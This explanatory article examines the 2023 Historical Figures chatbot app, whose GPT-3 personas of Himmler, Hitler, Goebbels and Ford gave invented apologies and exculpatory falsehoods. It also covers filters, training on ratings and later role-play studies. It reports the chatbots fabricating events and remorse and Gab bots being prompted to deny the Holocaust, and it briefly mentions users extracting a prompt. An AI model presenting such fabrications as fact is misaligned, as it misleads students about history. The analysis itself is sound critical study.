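# The Historical Figures chatbot app and its apologetic simulated Nazis, January 2023

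## What was the Historical Figures app?

Historical Figures was an iPhone app that appeared in January 2023 and let users exchange text messages with simulations of about 20,000 people from history. Sidhant Chadda, a software engineer, wrote the app, which used OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to generate replies. The simulations included Hitler and several of his senior officials, whose replies made the app briefly notorious. The Washington Post's *AI Chatbot Mimics Anyone in History* opens with the app's answer to a question about the legacy of Heinrich Himmler, who headed the SS and was a chief organiser of the Holocaust. "Unfortunately, my actions went much further than I intended," the app answered in Himmler's name, adding that he had "come to regret the terrible acts" of those under his command.

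Chadda, a 25-year-old Amazon employee, built the app alone as a side project. He got the idea while trying out GPT-3. "I was able to chat with some historical figures," he told Motherboard, Vice's technology site, in an interview retold by Mezha.Media, and he wanted other people to have the same experience. He gave a more personal reason in *Historical Figures*, his post on Product Hunt, a site where developers announce new software: reading history in "large chunks of text always made me fall asleep". JNS's *Controversial iPhone app lets you 'talk' to historical figures, including Hitler* says he recommended the app "particularly for young students", meaning those in elementary and middle school. He described it to The Washington Post as a rough draft of an educational tool.

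### From language model to character

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Given an opening passage, it adds a likely next word and repeats the step until the reply is complete. It does not look up facts in this process. Its replies are often true on subjects that the training text covers well, but they read just as smoothly when the coverage is thin or the question is odd.

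OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. It had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and its training text included books, websites and Wikipedia. By January 2023 the name covered a family of models, including InstructGPT, a GPT-3 model further trained to follow instructions (AIwire, 2022). The programmer Simon Willison wrote in a short note on OpenAI's prices that March that text-davinci-003 was the most powerful GPT-3 model developers could rent (Willison, *OpenAI*). Chadda may well have used that model, but he wrote only "GPT-3" on Product Hunt, so the exact version is uncertain.

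Although OpenAI had not designed GPT-3 for conversation, the independent game designer Jason Rohrer had used it that way in 2020 on a website called Project December. In this method, a developer's program sends the model a piece of text, called the prompt, and the model replies by continuing it. The prompt can contain instructions that the user never sees. For example, it might begin with a statement that the text is a conversation with Heinrich Himmler, who answers in the first person. The program then adds the user's question, followed by Himmler's name and a colon, as in the script of a play, so the most likely continuation is a speech by Himmler. The character that the model is told to speak as is called its persona. If the developer changes the name in the prompt to Cleopatra, the same model speaks as her, which is how one man working in his spare time could offer 20,000 personas.

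### GPT-3 or ChatGPT?

When a commenter on Product Hunt asked "Built on chatgpt?", Chadda replied, "yeah it's built off of GPT-3." Much of the coverage instead said the app ran on ChatGPT, the OpenAI chatbot that had appeared about a month before it. JNS wrote of "the ChatGPT algorithm", and Popular Science's *'Historical' AI chatbots aren't just inaccurate* called the app "ChatGPT-based". The mistake is understandable, since ChatGPT was the product readers had heard of.

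That "yeah" is a little unfortunate, because a reader could take it as a yes to both. The calendar settles the matter. Until 1 March 2023 people could reach ChatGPT only through OpenAI's own web page, as The Decoder's *OpenAI just opened ChatGPT-API* (2023) noted on the day this changed. In January an outside developer had no official way to put it inside an app, whereas the GPT-3 models were open to any paying customer. (Chadda's app received an update on 8 March, a week after the change. Whether he switched models then is an open question, but it has no bearing on what people saw in January.)

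The Washington Post came closer when it described GPT-3 as the system that powers ChatGPT, but it also conflated two models. ChatGPT was a further-trained version of GPT-3.5, a later series in the same family. OpenAI said ChatGPT could challenge incorrect premises and reject inappropriate requests, but the model behind Historical Figures may not have been able to do either.

### The path of a message

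Users started a conversation by choosing a figure from the list, as screenshots and the store description show. They then typed a question.

GPT-3 had no built-in Himmler persona, so the app must have wrapped the question in a prompt that named him, much as described above. It is not known how long that prompt was or whether it included instructions to be polite, truthful or true to character. GPT-3 also kept no memory between requests, so the app presumably had to resend the earlier messages with each new one to keep a chat coherent.

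The model then wrote its reply, and there is good evidence that it drew on its general training rather than a file about the person. Chadda told Motherboard that he had picked famous people because language models have "the most confidence and knowledge" about them, which would hardly matter if the app had been consulting an archive. The persona shaped the manner of the reply but did not remove the model's other knowledge, as PC Gamer found when it asked the simulated figures about video games. *Lee Harvey Oswald loves Morrowind and other things we learned* reports that the simulated Kurt Cobain says he does not know what Final Fantasy 14 is and then describes it accurately. The simulated Audrey Hepburn, who died in 1993, is well informed about Steam, an online game shop that opened ten years later.

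An output filter checked each reply before it reached the screen and withheld any that counted as hateful or otherwise unacceptable. Chadda told NBC News that when he detected racist, sexist or hateful output, "I actually omit the response entirely" (quoted in NDTV, 2023). When Motherboard's reporter asked the simulated Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, how he felt about the Jews, the app returned the error message "Our system has detected a hateful message." It added that it was leaving out the response so as not to spread hateful content. According to The Jerusalem Post, NBC News also got error messages when it asked the simulated Nazis for their general views on Jews.

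It is unclear from the notice whose message was hateful. The reporter's question was ordinary and Chadda spoke of the model's output, so GPT-3 had probably written something hateful and the filter caught it. It is less clear who supplied the filter. The Forward's *Artificial intelligence chat app lets you talk to virtual high-ranking Nazis* (2023) mentions a Reddit thread in which someone pointed out that GPT-3 flags controversial content, and the developer acknowledged the limitation. This suggests that Chadda relied at least partly on OpenAI's own checks.

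Replies that passed the filter appeared in the chat as the figure's own words. Chadda's description of the filter covers hatefulness but not accuracy, and one test suggests that no step caught made-up claims. Zane Cooper, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania with a master's degree in history, asked the simulated Fred Trump about playing beer pong with Senator Joe McCarthy, and the app replied with details of the game.

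### The figures, the store page and the coins

Chadda said he chose the 20,000 by ranking people's popularity during their own lifetimes. The examples he gave Motherboard were Genghis Khan and Jesus, whom he called "very popular during his time period". It is hard to see how anyone could measure popularity in the first century, and he may have used some present-day measure of fame. He said he stopped at 20,000 because the model would have had less text about people further down the list, which makes more sense.

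The app's figures included Plato, Abraham Lincoln, Princess Diana and Muhammad Ali, as well as Pol Pot, Charles Manson and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Users could also put several figures into one group chat. Chadda recommended this feature on Product Hunt and suggested putting Jesus, Hitler and Lincoln together. Motherboard's reporter tried Jesus with Stalin and Epstein. When asked about the other two, the simulated Jesus expressed "great respect" for both and admired their commitment to making a difference in the world. Some people asked the figures for opinions on the news. The Israeli site Walla asked the simulated David Ben-Gurion, the country's first prime minister, about changing the justice system, which was then a disputed issue in Israel. It replied that the system "must be constantly evaluated and improved".

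Apple's App Store listed the app in its Education category, with an age rating of nine and up. In late January, Popular Science found it ranked 76th among educational apps. Chadda's store description, preserved in AppFollow's copy of the listing, *Historical Figures Chat*, offered "a realistic conversation experience, making it feel like you're really talking" to the figures. But each chat opened with the warning "I may not be historically accurate, please verify factual information," which reads as if the dead person were giving it. A note on the app's homepage described the conversations as a "best guess" from limited data.

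The app was free to download, and most of its figures were free to use, according to Israel Noticias' *Denuncian a un chatbot por generar respuestas arrepentidas de altos cargos nazis*, a Spanish version of a Times of Israel report. Users unlocked the others with coins, which the app sold for real money. Hitler cost 500 coins, or about $15.99, and Jesus cost 50, or about $1.60 at the same rate. Goebbels was free. A screenshot of the button, which read "Unlock Adolf Hitler for 500 coins", circulated widely among critics. Chadda reported on Product Hunt that people were "definitely buying coins". He told NBC News that he was rethinking the pricing, including Hitler's, but had costs to cover. OpenAI charged developers to use its models, and every question required another call to GPT-3.

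### Launch and spread

The app came out in the first days of January 2023. Israel National News dates the release to the first week of the month. NBC News' *AI bot that lets you chat with Jesus, Hitler* (2023), which appeared by 20 January, says the app had been out for two weeks. Motherboard says a week and a half, which would put the release a few days later. The app attracted little notice for most of that time.

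That changed on Wednesday 18 January, when Cooper saw a tweet praising the app's educational possibilities, downloaded the app and asked the simulated Henry Ford about his antisemitism, which the real Ford had spread through his own newspaper. Cooper posted the evasive answers on Twitter and commented that the app "can't go anywhere NEAR a classroom". The same day, another user joked about how much he had learned about "this Himmler guy" and posted a chat in which the simulated Himmler apologised. Israel National News reported that tweets about the app had passed six million views by Thursday.

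Press coverage followed within a day. *In the Media*, a list of media appearances kept by Cooper's department, the Annenberg School for Communication, dates the articles in Vice, The Forward and The Times of Israel to 19 January and the one in The Washington Post to 31 January. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, added the app to its public register of AI incidents in an entry dated 24 January, *AI Chatbot Sparks Outrage for Simulating Conversations with Hitler* (2023).

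The reports give different figures for the number of users, mostly because they date from different days and count different things. Motherboard reported on 19 January that more than 6,000 people had downloaded and used the app. A day or so later, NBC News gave a figure of about 9,000, which The Jerusalem Post described as sign-ups and Israel National News as downloads. By the end of the month, Chadda was telling The Washington Post that the app had been downloaded tens of thousands of times and that investors were interested. The 9,000 figure also came from Chadda, and there is no independent count to check either number against.

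He also told NBC News that people were asking the app 4,000 to 5,000 questions every 15 minutes. That is 16,000 to 20,000 an hour, or about two an hour for each of the 9,000 users, day and night, so either the rate must have been a peak or the user count was already out of date. Either way, the audience on Twitter was far larger. Six million views is more than 600 for each person who had the app, so most people who formed an opinion of the simulated Himmler in that first week had probably seen it in someone else's screenshot.

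## What did the simulated Nazis say, and what does the record show?

The replies that caused the outrage came from simulations of Hitler, Himmler, Goebbels, Reinhard Heydrich and Adolf Eichmann. Heydrich ran the Nazi security police, and Eichmann organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. Some replies expressed remorse that the real man never showed. Others denied or played down his responsibility, and the simulated Hitler justified the killing while regretting it. A single reply often did two of these things, so readers could take the same screenshot as either an apology or a denial.

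What the real men said and did is well documented. The evidence about the app is much thinner.

### How good is the evidence about the app?

Everything known about these replies comes from screenshots that users posted and from short tests by reporters. Chadda reported thousands of questions every 15 minutes, while the press quoted perhaps a dozen answers from the Nazi figures. Those answers are not a random sample, because users posted what amused or appalled them and reporters chose the names and subjects most likely to go wrong. The output filter also removed the most hateful replies before anyone could take a screenshot, so the surviving ones are probably milder than what GPT-3 wrote. The quoted answers show that the app could produce a remorseful Nazi, but not how often it did.

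A bigger problem is that most reports of the Nazi chats print the reply without the question. A leading question can determine the answer, as Cooper showed with his beer pong experiment. Models like GPT-3 also usually generate text with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. No report mentions anyone repeating a question to see whether the answer changed.

Even the wording is sometimes doubtful. The Jerusalem Post quotes Chadda as telling NBC News that he will "actually delete the output completely" when it is hateful, whereas The Daily Wire's *AI App That Lets Users Talk To Historical Figures Slammed* quotes the same interview as "actually omit the response entirely". The most likely explanation is that someone translated the remark out of English and someone else translated it back, so the Post's quotations from the simulated Hitler are reliable for their meaning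 but not for their exact words.

### Himmler

The Washington Post asked the simulated Himmler a seemingly neutral question about his legacy. He said that his actions had gone further than he intended and that he regretted acts "committed in my name and under my command". The remorse is invented, though the reply at least includes an admission that he was in charge.

In a second chat, which a user posted as screenshots, the simulated Himmler said he had overseen only "some aspects of the Holocaust", insisted that he had neither liked nor enjoyed it, and said he deeply regretted it, according to Israel National News. Several outlets described this chat as a denial, although he admits a role in the quoted words.

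Science Times' *Historical Figures AI App Criticized For Giving Inaccurate Versions of Deceased Individuals* (2023), which retells a report in the British newspaper Metro, reports that the simulated Himmler called the Holocaust an "abhorrent and terrible event" and said there was nothing enjoyable about it. When the user blamed him for it, he conceded that he had been the leader of Nazi Germany but said this did not mean he had enjoyed it. Hitler was the leader, so either the app made an error or a reporter misquoted "a leader". Himmler's answers suggest that the user had asked whether he liked what he did, but the article does not include the question. He admitted a role, played it down and turned to his feelings. The Daily Wire describes a chat in which Himmler "denies any responsibility", but it does not quote the chat and may well mean this same exchange.

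The real Himmler described his part to senior SS officers on 4 October 1943, in a three-hour speech at Posen, now Poznań, in occupied Poland. In the translation in Yad Vashem's *From a Speech by Himmler before Senior SS Officers in Poznan*, he promised to speak "in complete frankness" about something they would never discuss in public. In the next passage, as given by the British Holocaust education site 70 Voices, he named the subject as "the extermination of the Jewish people" and said that most of the men present knew what it was to see 100, 500 or 1,000 corpses lying together. He told them they had seen it through and "remained decent", and he called this an unwritten "page of glory" in their history.

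The Posen speech is about as good as evidence of this kind gets, because Himmler was talking to accomplices and expected the subject to stay secret, so he had little reason to posture for outsiders. He corrected a draft of the transcript by hand, and his staff typed a clean copy, which was found among SS files after the war. A sound recording also survives and differs from the transcript only in small ways. The National WWII Museum's *The Exterminationist Mindset* notes that prisoners at the Treblinka extermination camp had risen up on 2 August, two months before the speech. By then the killing had been going on for more than two years, and nobody who heard Himmler at Posen could have thought it had gone further than he intended.

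The simulated Himmler's line about not enjoying it is the closest the app came to the real man. At Posen, Himmler presented mass murder as a hard duty that had toughened his men, but he was proud of it, while the simulated Himmler used the same idea as an excuse. Even in April 1945, when he met Norbert Masur of the World Jewish Congress, the real Himmler offered justifications and no remorse.

### Hitler

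NBC News obtained the best-known Hitler reply in its own test. The Daily Wire and The Jerusalem Post both quote the simulated Hitler as saying that killing the Jews "was a terrible mistake". Only The Jerusalem Post includes the second half of the answer, in which he also called the killing "necessary" because, he claimed, the Jews had posed a threat to Germany and Europe. Neither outlet gives the question that prompted the reply.

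The two halves contradict each other, and only the first is new. Hitler dictated his political testament in his Berlin bunker and signed it on 29 April 1945, the day before he killed himself. He had lost the war and was addressing posterity, so he could have called the killing a mistake if he had come to think it was one. Instead he blamed the Jews for the war. In the translation on PHDN, a French site that rebuts Holocaust denial, he calls them "the real criminal of this murderous struggle" and recalls his warning that this criminal would have to atone, "even if by more humane means". Historians generally read "more humane means" as a reference to the gas chambers.

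The regret has no basis in the record, but the claim about a threat is Hitler's own argument in milder language. The output filter allowed a stated reason for murdering the Jews, perhaps because it came with an apology.

### Goebbels

The simulated Goebbels gave the widest range of answers. When Motherboard's reporter asked how he felt about the Jews, the app showed the filter's error message and, according to Mezha.Media, the line "I can't answer that." JNS reported that he told another user he felt guilty about the "persecution of the Jews". In a chat that The Daily Wire mentions, he said that "anti-Semitism was wrong."

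The longest answer survives in Spanish, in Israel Noticias. In it, the simulated Goebbels says he had heard of atrocities in the camps but did not know that anyone was systematically murdering Jews. He claims that he fiercely opposed every attempt to harm them, spoke out in public whenever he could, and even gave orders to prevent violence against them.

These accounts are inconsistent, because a man who had opposed every attack on the Jews would have little reason to feel guilty about their persecution. Nothing in the app required its answers to agree, so two pupils in the same classroom could have received conflicting accounts of the same man.

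The long answer makes claims that the historian can check one at a time:

- **He spoke out in public.** He did the reverse. Israel Noticias quotes what he wrote in 1941, when he told readers that Germany was bringing about the annihilation of the Jewish race in Europe and that pity or regret was entirely out of place.
- **He tried to prevent violence.** In November 1938 his speech to party leaders in Munich set off Kristallnacht, the pogrom in which Nazis burned synagogues and murdered Jews across Germany.
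- **He did not know about systematic murder.** In his diary for 27 March 1942 he described the deportation of Jews from the Lublin district of occupied Poland. He called the procedure barbaric and estimated that about 60 per cent of them would have to be "liquidated", while 40 per cent could be put to work.

The diary is the most damaging of these because it includes percentages, which are hard to reconcile with ignorance. Ignorance is the one claim that his public speeches and articles could not fully rule out, since he might in theory have been boasting about something he only half understood.

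Simulated figures other than the Nazis also claimed to have protected their victims. A user asked the simulated Jimmy Savile, a British television presenter whom an ITV documentary had exposed as a sexual predator, whether he had committed crimes against children. According to Science Times, the simulated Savile denied it and said he had dedicated his life to helping young people.

*AI and the Holocaust* (Makhortykh, 2024), a paper for UNESCO and the World Jewish Congress, reports that the app falsely portrayed Goebbels and others like him as men who had taken no deliberate part in the Holocaust and had even tried to stop the violence. But the paper relies on the press reports of January 2023, so it should not count as independent evidence of what the app said.

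### Heydrich and Eichmann

Only one reply from the simulated Heydrich is available, and only in summary. He said he thought the Holocaust was a tragedy, according to The Daily Wire. The outlet does not give his exact words or the question, or say who held the chat.

The real Heydrich chaired the Wannsee conference, a meeting of senior officials in a Berlin villa on 20 January 1942. Eichmann prepared the minutes, which list the Jewish population of Europe country by country, about 11 million people, including those in Britain and neutral Switzerland. They set out a plan to send Jews east as forced labour, under which most would die and the survivors would be "treated accordingly". The language is evasive, but the minutes show that Heydrich presided over plans for the killing and was not a bystander to it.

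The reply is also anachronistic, because the simulated Heydrich judged the Holocaust as a past event and used a name for it that the real Heydrich would not have known. Heydrich died in June 1942, after Czechoslovak agents attacked his car in Prague. The killing reached its height in the months after his death, and "the Holocaust" became its usual English name only decades later. The reply resembles a later account, and in a sense the model's words came from such accounts.

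Eichmann's case is less clear-cut. Israel Noticias reported that the simulated Eichmann told a user his past weighed on his conscience every day. Unlike the others, the real Eichmann lived to answer questions at length. Israeli agents captured him in Argentina, and Israel tried him and hanged him in 1962. At his trial he condemned the extermination of the Jews as a crime but insisted that he had only obeyed orders. A reply in which he deplored the killing would therefore have had some basis, but a claim to feel personal guilt every day conflicts with that defence.

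### Henry Ford, the hard case

Cooper's chat with the simulated Henry Ford is the best documented, because he posted it under his own name and explained what he was doing. He deliberately opened with Ford's antisemitism. He told The Forward that a question about the assembly line would have produced "a stock Wikipedia response", and he expected the app to fail on a harder topic.

The simulated Ford said that he did not hate Jews, and that the articles in Ford's newspaper, the Dearborn Independent, "were wrong and offensive, and I deeply regret them". He added that his reputation as an antisemite rested on "a few isolated incidents". In Israel Noticias's version, he also defended himself by saying he had believed that certain individuals, whatever their religion or origin, were poisoning the public's minds and that someone had to stop them. JNS also quotes him as saying he had "always believed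 in equality for everyone" regardless of religion.

Much of this is false. The Independent's articles were too numerous to be a few isolated incidents, and they filled four volumes when Ford's company republished them as *The International Jew*. They targeted Jews as a people, so the line about individuals of any religion is also false.

The real Ford did apologise. In the summer of 1927 he issued a public statement over his signature that retracted his newspaper's charges against the Jews and asked their forgiveness. He claimed he had been too busy to follow what the paper printed and was mortified to find out.

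Historians have good reasons to distrust Ford's apology. Aaron Sapiro, a Jewish lawyer whom Ford's newspaper had attacked, was suing Ford for libel, and the apology helped end the case. Louis Marshall, president of the American Jewish Committee, drafted the text. Harry Bennett, one of Ford's closest aides, later wrote that he had signed Ford's name to it. In 1938 Ford accepted a medal from Hitler's government.

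Still, this one sentence is not a fabrication if fabrication means attributing words to someone without any historical evidence. Anyone who had read about the 1927 statement could write that Ford had called the articles wrong and regretted them, and GPT-3's training text very probably included accounts of it. Cooper told The Forward that the app attributed remorse to people who had never displayed any. That is true of Himmler and Hitler, but Ford did express remorse in writing, whether or not he felt it.

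A better criticism of the simulated Ford is that it presented a disputed public apology as a plain account of Ford's beliefs. None of the published replies mentions the lawsuit, Marshall or the medal. A history teacher could use the real episode to discuss who wrote the apology and why.

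## Why did the simulated Nazis apologise?

The app's prompt and chat logs are not public, so the cause can only be inferred. The apologies most likely had several causes. GPT-3's training text contained a lot of modern writing that condemns the Holocaust. OpenAI had probably trained the model further on the preferences of human raters, who would tend to favour a contrite answer over a proud one. Chadda's output filter then hid some of the replies that were neither contrite nor polite. Of these causes, Chadda talked about only the filter, which probably explains the least.

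### What the filter could do

The Forward treated Chadda's admission on Reddit that GPT-3 flags controversial content as a hint of why the app played down genocide. This explanation has some merit, because a filter that withholds hateful replies changes the mix of replies that users see.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user puts one question to the simulated Himmler 100 times, and GPT-3 writes 40 hateful replies, 15 remorseful ones and 45 of other kinds, such as evasions and plain biography. The filter withholds the 40 hateful replies, so the user sees 60, of which 15 are remorseful. The share of remorseful replies rises from 15 to 25 per cent, which makes Himmler seem a good deal sorrier, although GPT-3 has written no additional remorseful replies.

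More generally, suppose that a share *r* of all replies are remorseful and that the filter withholds a share *h*, none of them remorseful. The remorseful share of the visible replies is then *r* / (1 − *h*). If *r* is zero, this share is zero however strict the filter is. The filter can only hide replies, so GPT-3 must have written the line about regretting "the terrible acts".

The formula also provides a rough test. If only 2 in 100 replies were remorseful, the filter would have had to withhold 96 for half of the visible replies to be remorseful. Users would then have seen an error message almost every time, because the app replaced each withheld reply with a notice instead of asking the model for another.

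Testers did see that notice, but the reports link it only to questions about Jews in general. The Washington Post's question about Himmler's legacy went through and produced an apology. This evidence is not decisive, because nobody counted the errors and people are less likely to post an error message than an apology from Himmler. Still, if the filter had been blocking nearly everything, somebody would probably have complained that the Nazi chatbots didn't answer.

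### Training on human ratings

Semafor reported a conversation in which Prometheus, a Microsoft chatbot, began to answer a question, abruptly deleted the text and refused to go on. When the reporter asked why, it apologised and added that the Holocaust "was a terrible event in human history". Nobody had told Prometheus to speak as a Nazi, yet its words are close to those of the simulated Himmler, who called the Holocaust an "abhorrent and terrible event". His remorse looks a lot like the way a chatbot ordinarily talks, put into the first person.

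GPT-3 did not always write that way. The AI Incident Database includes a 2020 complaint from the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane, who had asked GPT-3 for a philosophical text about Ethiopia and received one she described as factually wrong and "grossly racist".

OpenAI gave the instruction-following models it introduced in 2022 further training. This kind of training is now usually called safety training, though OpenAI also meant it to make the models more useful. In the fullest version of the method, people wrote good answers to sample requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The model then produced several answers to the same request, and people ranked them from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to give any answer a numerical score.

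The reward model's scores correspond to predictions about the raters. If answer A has the score *r*(A) and answer B has the score *r*(B), the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

Two answers with equal scores give a probability of one half, and a two-point lead gives about 88 per cent. In the last step, OpenAI adjusted the language model over many rounds so that its answers received higher scores.

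Training on raters' preferences could produce an apologetic Himmler. If a rater had to choose between a reply in which Himmler is proud of the killing and one in which he regrets it, the proud reply would be closer to the historical record, but most people would be uncomfortable giving it the higher mark. This could affect the app even if no rater had ever seen a Himmler chat, because the reward model also scores answers unlike any in its training, and a general preference for decent sentiments would carry over to them. A panel of historians might have preferred the proud reply, but OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that the method fits a model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly the raters and the researchers themselves.

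The method made GPT-3 better at following instructions, not just nicer. In OpenAI's tests, the trained model wrote about a quarter fewer toxic replies than the original when the prompt asked for respectful language, but more toxic text when the prompt asked for that. So the hidden prompt in Historical Figures could have mattered a great deal. If Chadda had included a line about being friendly and suitable for children, the model would largely have been following instructions when it made Himmler apologise.

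Chadda never named a version, but the app probably used one of these models. The strongest candidate is text-davinci-003, which appeared in late November 2022, about five weeks before the app. The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* describes the model's training on human feedback and reports a warning from OpenAI's Jan Leike that it still had "important limitations", including that it sometimes made things up.

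Cheaper models were also available. *GPT-3 models* (Chris, 2023), a user's post on Microsoft's help forum, listed the current models at the end of January as text-davinci-003 and three smaller ones whose names also began with "text-", the prefix for instruction-following models. OpenAI had trained most of the older instruction-following models by a simpler method, in which the model imitated answers written by people and its own answers that raters had scored seven out of seven. Human ratings had therefore shaped nearly every model a new developer was likely to choose. OpenAI still sold the original GPT-3 without this training, but it was harder to use for a chat app.

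The best evidence for this explanation is that so many figures sounded alike. Futurism found that the simulated Andrew Jackson, a US president who owned almost 100 slaves, presented himself as a champion of racial equality. The simulated Jesus, according to Mezha.Media, advised a reporter against marijuana, and against oxycodone "even if it's prescribed by a doctor". Cooper told The Washington Post it was as if the ghosts had all "hired the same PR consultants". The books about Jackson, Ford and Himmler have little in common, so it would be odd if they alone gave the men one voice. Training that gave all 20,000 personas the same manner would explain the similarity.

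The denials are harder to explain. A rater who dislikes hatred has no obvious reason to favour lies, such as the simulated Goebbels's claim to have opposed all violence against Jews. The training may have favoured a speaker with acceptable views, whatever his past. The model could give Goebbels such views by making him repent or by portraying him as innocent, and either would seem decent to someone who did not know the facts.

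### The text the model learned from

An apology might have been a likely continuation even without any ratings. How likely a reply to a question for Himmler is depends on all the text that resembles such an exchange, and very little of that text is by Himmler. His speech at Posen is one document, while countless encyclopedia entries, school essays, memoirs and newspaper articles call the Holocaust a terrible crime. A model writing about the Holocaust as Himmler can easily combine his first person with the moral judgement in those other texts.

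The wording of the question would also make an apology more likely. The Washington Post asked the simulated Himmler about his "legacy", a word for looking back on a finished life. Himmler's audience at Posen did not ask him about his legacy, and dead villains answer such questions mainly in fiction and classroom exercises, where repentance makes a satisfying ending. Asking whether Himmler is sorry already suggests an apology.

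The model could also have drawn on real testimony from other Nazis. Hitler, Himmler and Goebbels killed themselves in 1945 and Heydrich was already dead, so none of them had to account for the Holocaust in court. The senior Nazis who did were on trial for their lives. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, accepted a share of responsibility for the regime's crimes at Nuremberg and publicly denied having known about the murder of the Jews. The simulated Goebbels offered a similar defence, saying he had heard of atrocities but not of systematic killing. Nobody can show that GPT-3 took this defence from such testimony, but text about Nazis under questioning is largely about men like Speer.

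Some replies do contain traces of later writing. The simulated Heydrich referred to "the Holocaust", a name the real man would not have known, and the simulated Ford's regret matches a statement Ford issued in 1927. A general preference for pleasant answers would not produce details like these. Tracing them to specific sources is difficult because OpenAI has not published the full training text. When Popular Science asked ChatGPT to cite its sources, it named nothing more specific than "publicly available sources".

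The source text cannot be the whole explanation either, because the internet also contains plenty of material admiring the Nazis, and GPT-3 learned from that too. The error messages suggest that it still wrote hateful replies in January 2023, so any training on ratings had not removed them. To separate the effect of the text from that of the ratings, someone would have had to put the same questions many times to GPT-3 with and without the further training. No report from the time describes anyone doing so.

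### Do later models behave the same way?

Later models still play bad people less well than good ones, although they do not always fail by apologising. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 800 fictional characters, divided equally among four moral levels: paragons such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*, flawed but good people, egoists, and villains such as the cruel boy king Joffrey Baratheon. Each model received a character profile, a scene and an instruction to perform as "an expert actor", then wrote what came next.

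Other language models then acted as judges. They listed every place where the writing departed from the character and gave each lapse a severity from 1 to 5. The score was

*S* = 5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*D*ₘ + 0.15*T*,

where *D* is the sum of the severities, *D*ₘ is the worst single one and *T* is the number of turns the character spoke. A character with lapses of 3 and 2 over eight turns would score 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 1.2, or 3.4.

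The average score was 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between the flawed but good characters and the egoists, so the difficulty began with characters who were merely selfish. Changing the prompt from "you are playing" a character to "you are" that character made almost no difference. Letting a model reason before it wrote did not help either.

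Yi and colleagues blame safety training. They point out that Anthropic's Claude models, which have a reputation for strict safety training, ranked much lower as villains than as general chatbots. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 2.48 on villains, against 2.96 for the best model, GLM-4.6. This is suggestive, but DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max scored lowest, and Yi and colleagues don't single them out as especially safety-trained. A cleaner test would compare one model before and after the training, as with GPT-3.

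The typical failure was also quite unlike the simulated Himmler's. In one scene, two scheming fantasy rulers were supposed to outwit each other, but Claude Opus 4.1 had them trade insults and threats. The judges deducted the most points for traits such as hypocrisy and deceit, which the models replaced with plain aggression. The difference from Himmler may be partly because the profiles told the models that a villain was cruel or manipulative, whereas Chadda's prompt may have contained little more than a name. The villains also spoke to other characters inside a story, rather than to a stranger from the present who asked them to judge their own lives. The study is good evidence that the models of late 2025 softened or flattened wickedness, but weak evidence that they would have made Himmler apologise.

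Chatbots of real people are a closer comparison. In 2024 a doctoral researcher built one of Hedy Lamarr, the Austrian-born film star and inventor, and showed it for 25 days at an exhibition in Bergen, Norway. It ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with 64 instructions about Lamarr's life and manner of speaking. Lamarr's parents were Jewish, and one instruction was to mention their objection to her first husband, an arms manufacturer with ties to Mussolini and Hitler. The chatbot spoke only of "a difficult marriage". It avoided antisemitism, Nazism and Lamarr's Jewish ancestry unless visitors asked precise questions, and even then it tended to answer with platitudes such as "My heritage is one of culture and resilience."

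In this case, the researcher's word list screened what visitors typed but not the chatbot's replies. The blandness therefore seems to have come from GPT-4o mini itself rather than from the filter, despite an instruction to the contrary.

In 2025, a simulated Anne Frank from SchoolAI, a company that makes classroom chatbots, behaved similarly. It would not name the Nazis as responsible for her death and suggested learning from the past "instead of focusing on blame". Frank was a victim, so the chatbot had no guilt of hers to soften. A perpetrator who apologises and a victim who accuses nobody both remove conflict from the conversation, which suggests that the models were avoiding blame in general and had no particular tendency to flatter Nazis.

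Developers could get very different results when they wanted them. In January 2024 Gizmodo described Adolf GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT whose maker had uploaded Hitler's book *Mein Kampf*. It read out excerpts on request and kept calling its answers "my version of history". OpenAI's later models had been through more safety training than GPT-3, and yet Hitler's own words were enough to pull this one towards Hitler's own account. That fits the idea that the simulated Nazis of 2023 apologised partly because they had no such text in front of them. (Gizmodo does not report asking Adolf GPT whether it was sorry, so the contrast is incomplete.)

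Instructions could have the same effect. Gilbert reports in *Gab's Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust* that the far-right social network Gab offered almost 100 chatbots, including a Hitler, and that several questioned whether the Holocaust had happened. Users got Gab's default chatbot to reveal its prompt, which included the line "You believe the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated." Gab may have used a less restrained model than OpenAI's, so it is hard to say how much that line contributed.

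Hello History, a rival to Chadda's app, moved in the same direction for more respectable reasons. The launch post for its second version, preserved on hunted.space, described its historical figures as "now more willing to discuss controversies" and called this a "highly requested feature".

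## What did critics object to, and how did the developer answer?

Critics objected that the app invented remorse, hid its sources, might please antisemites, and charged users to talk to Hitler while allowing nine-year-olds to use it. Chadda commented on most of these objections, but rarely to the people who had raised them. He gave interviews to Motherboard, NBC News and Rolling Stone soon after the screenshots spread, but The Forward could not reach him and Popular Science got no response. Some of his replies therefore only partly addressed the objections.

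### Are invented apologies just political lies?

Zane Cooper, the doctoral student who had questioned the simulated Henry Ford, said nobody should use the app in classrooms "in any form". He was thinking of pupils who do not already know the answers to their questions. In an interview with The Forward, he asked whether the "AI ghost of Henry Ford" would be honest with them about Ford's antisemitism, and answered with "a profound no". In a tweet quoted by Israel Noticias, Alyssa Sepinwall, a historian at California State University San Marcos, called the bot vile and complained that it was now making excuses for Goebbels.

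Chadda defended the app by telling NBC News that real people "are not always 100% honest", in remarks quoted in NDTV's *AI app faces backlash*. He said a politician would give a political answer, and he thought that was "more honest from the historical perspective".

This argument has some merit, since a simulated Himmler who told every stranger the truth would be inaccurate. *Understanding Holocaust Distortion* (2021), a guide from the intergovernmental International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance, traces Holocaust denial back to the Nazis themselves, who called murder "special treatment" and forced prisoners to dig up mass graves and destroy the corpses.

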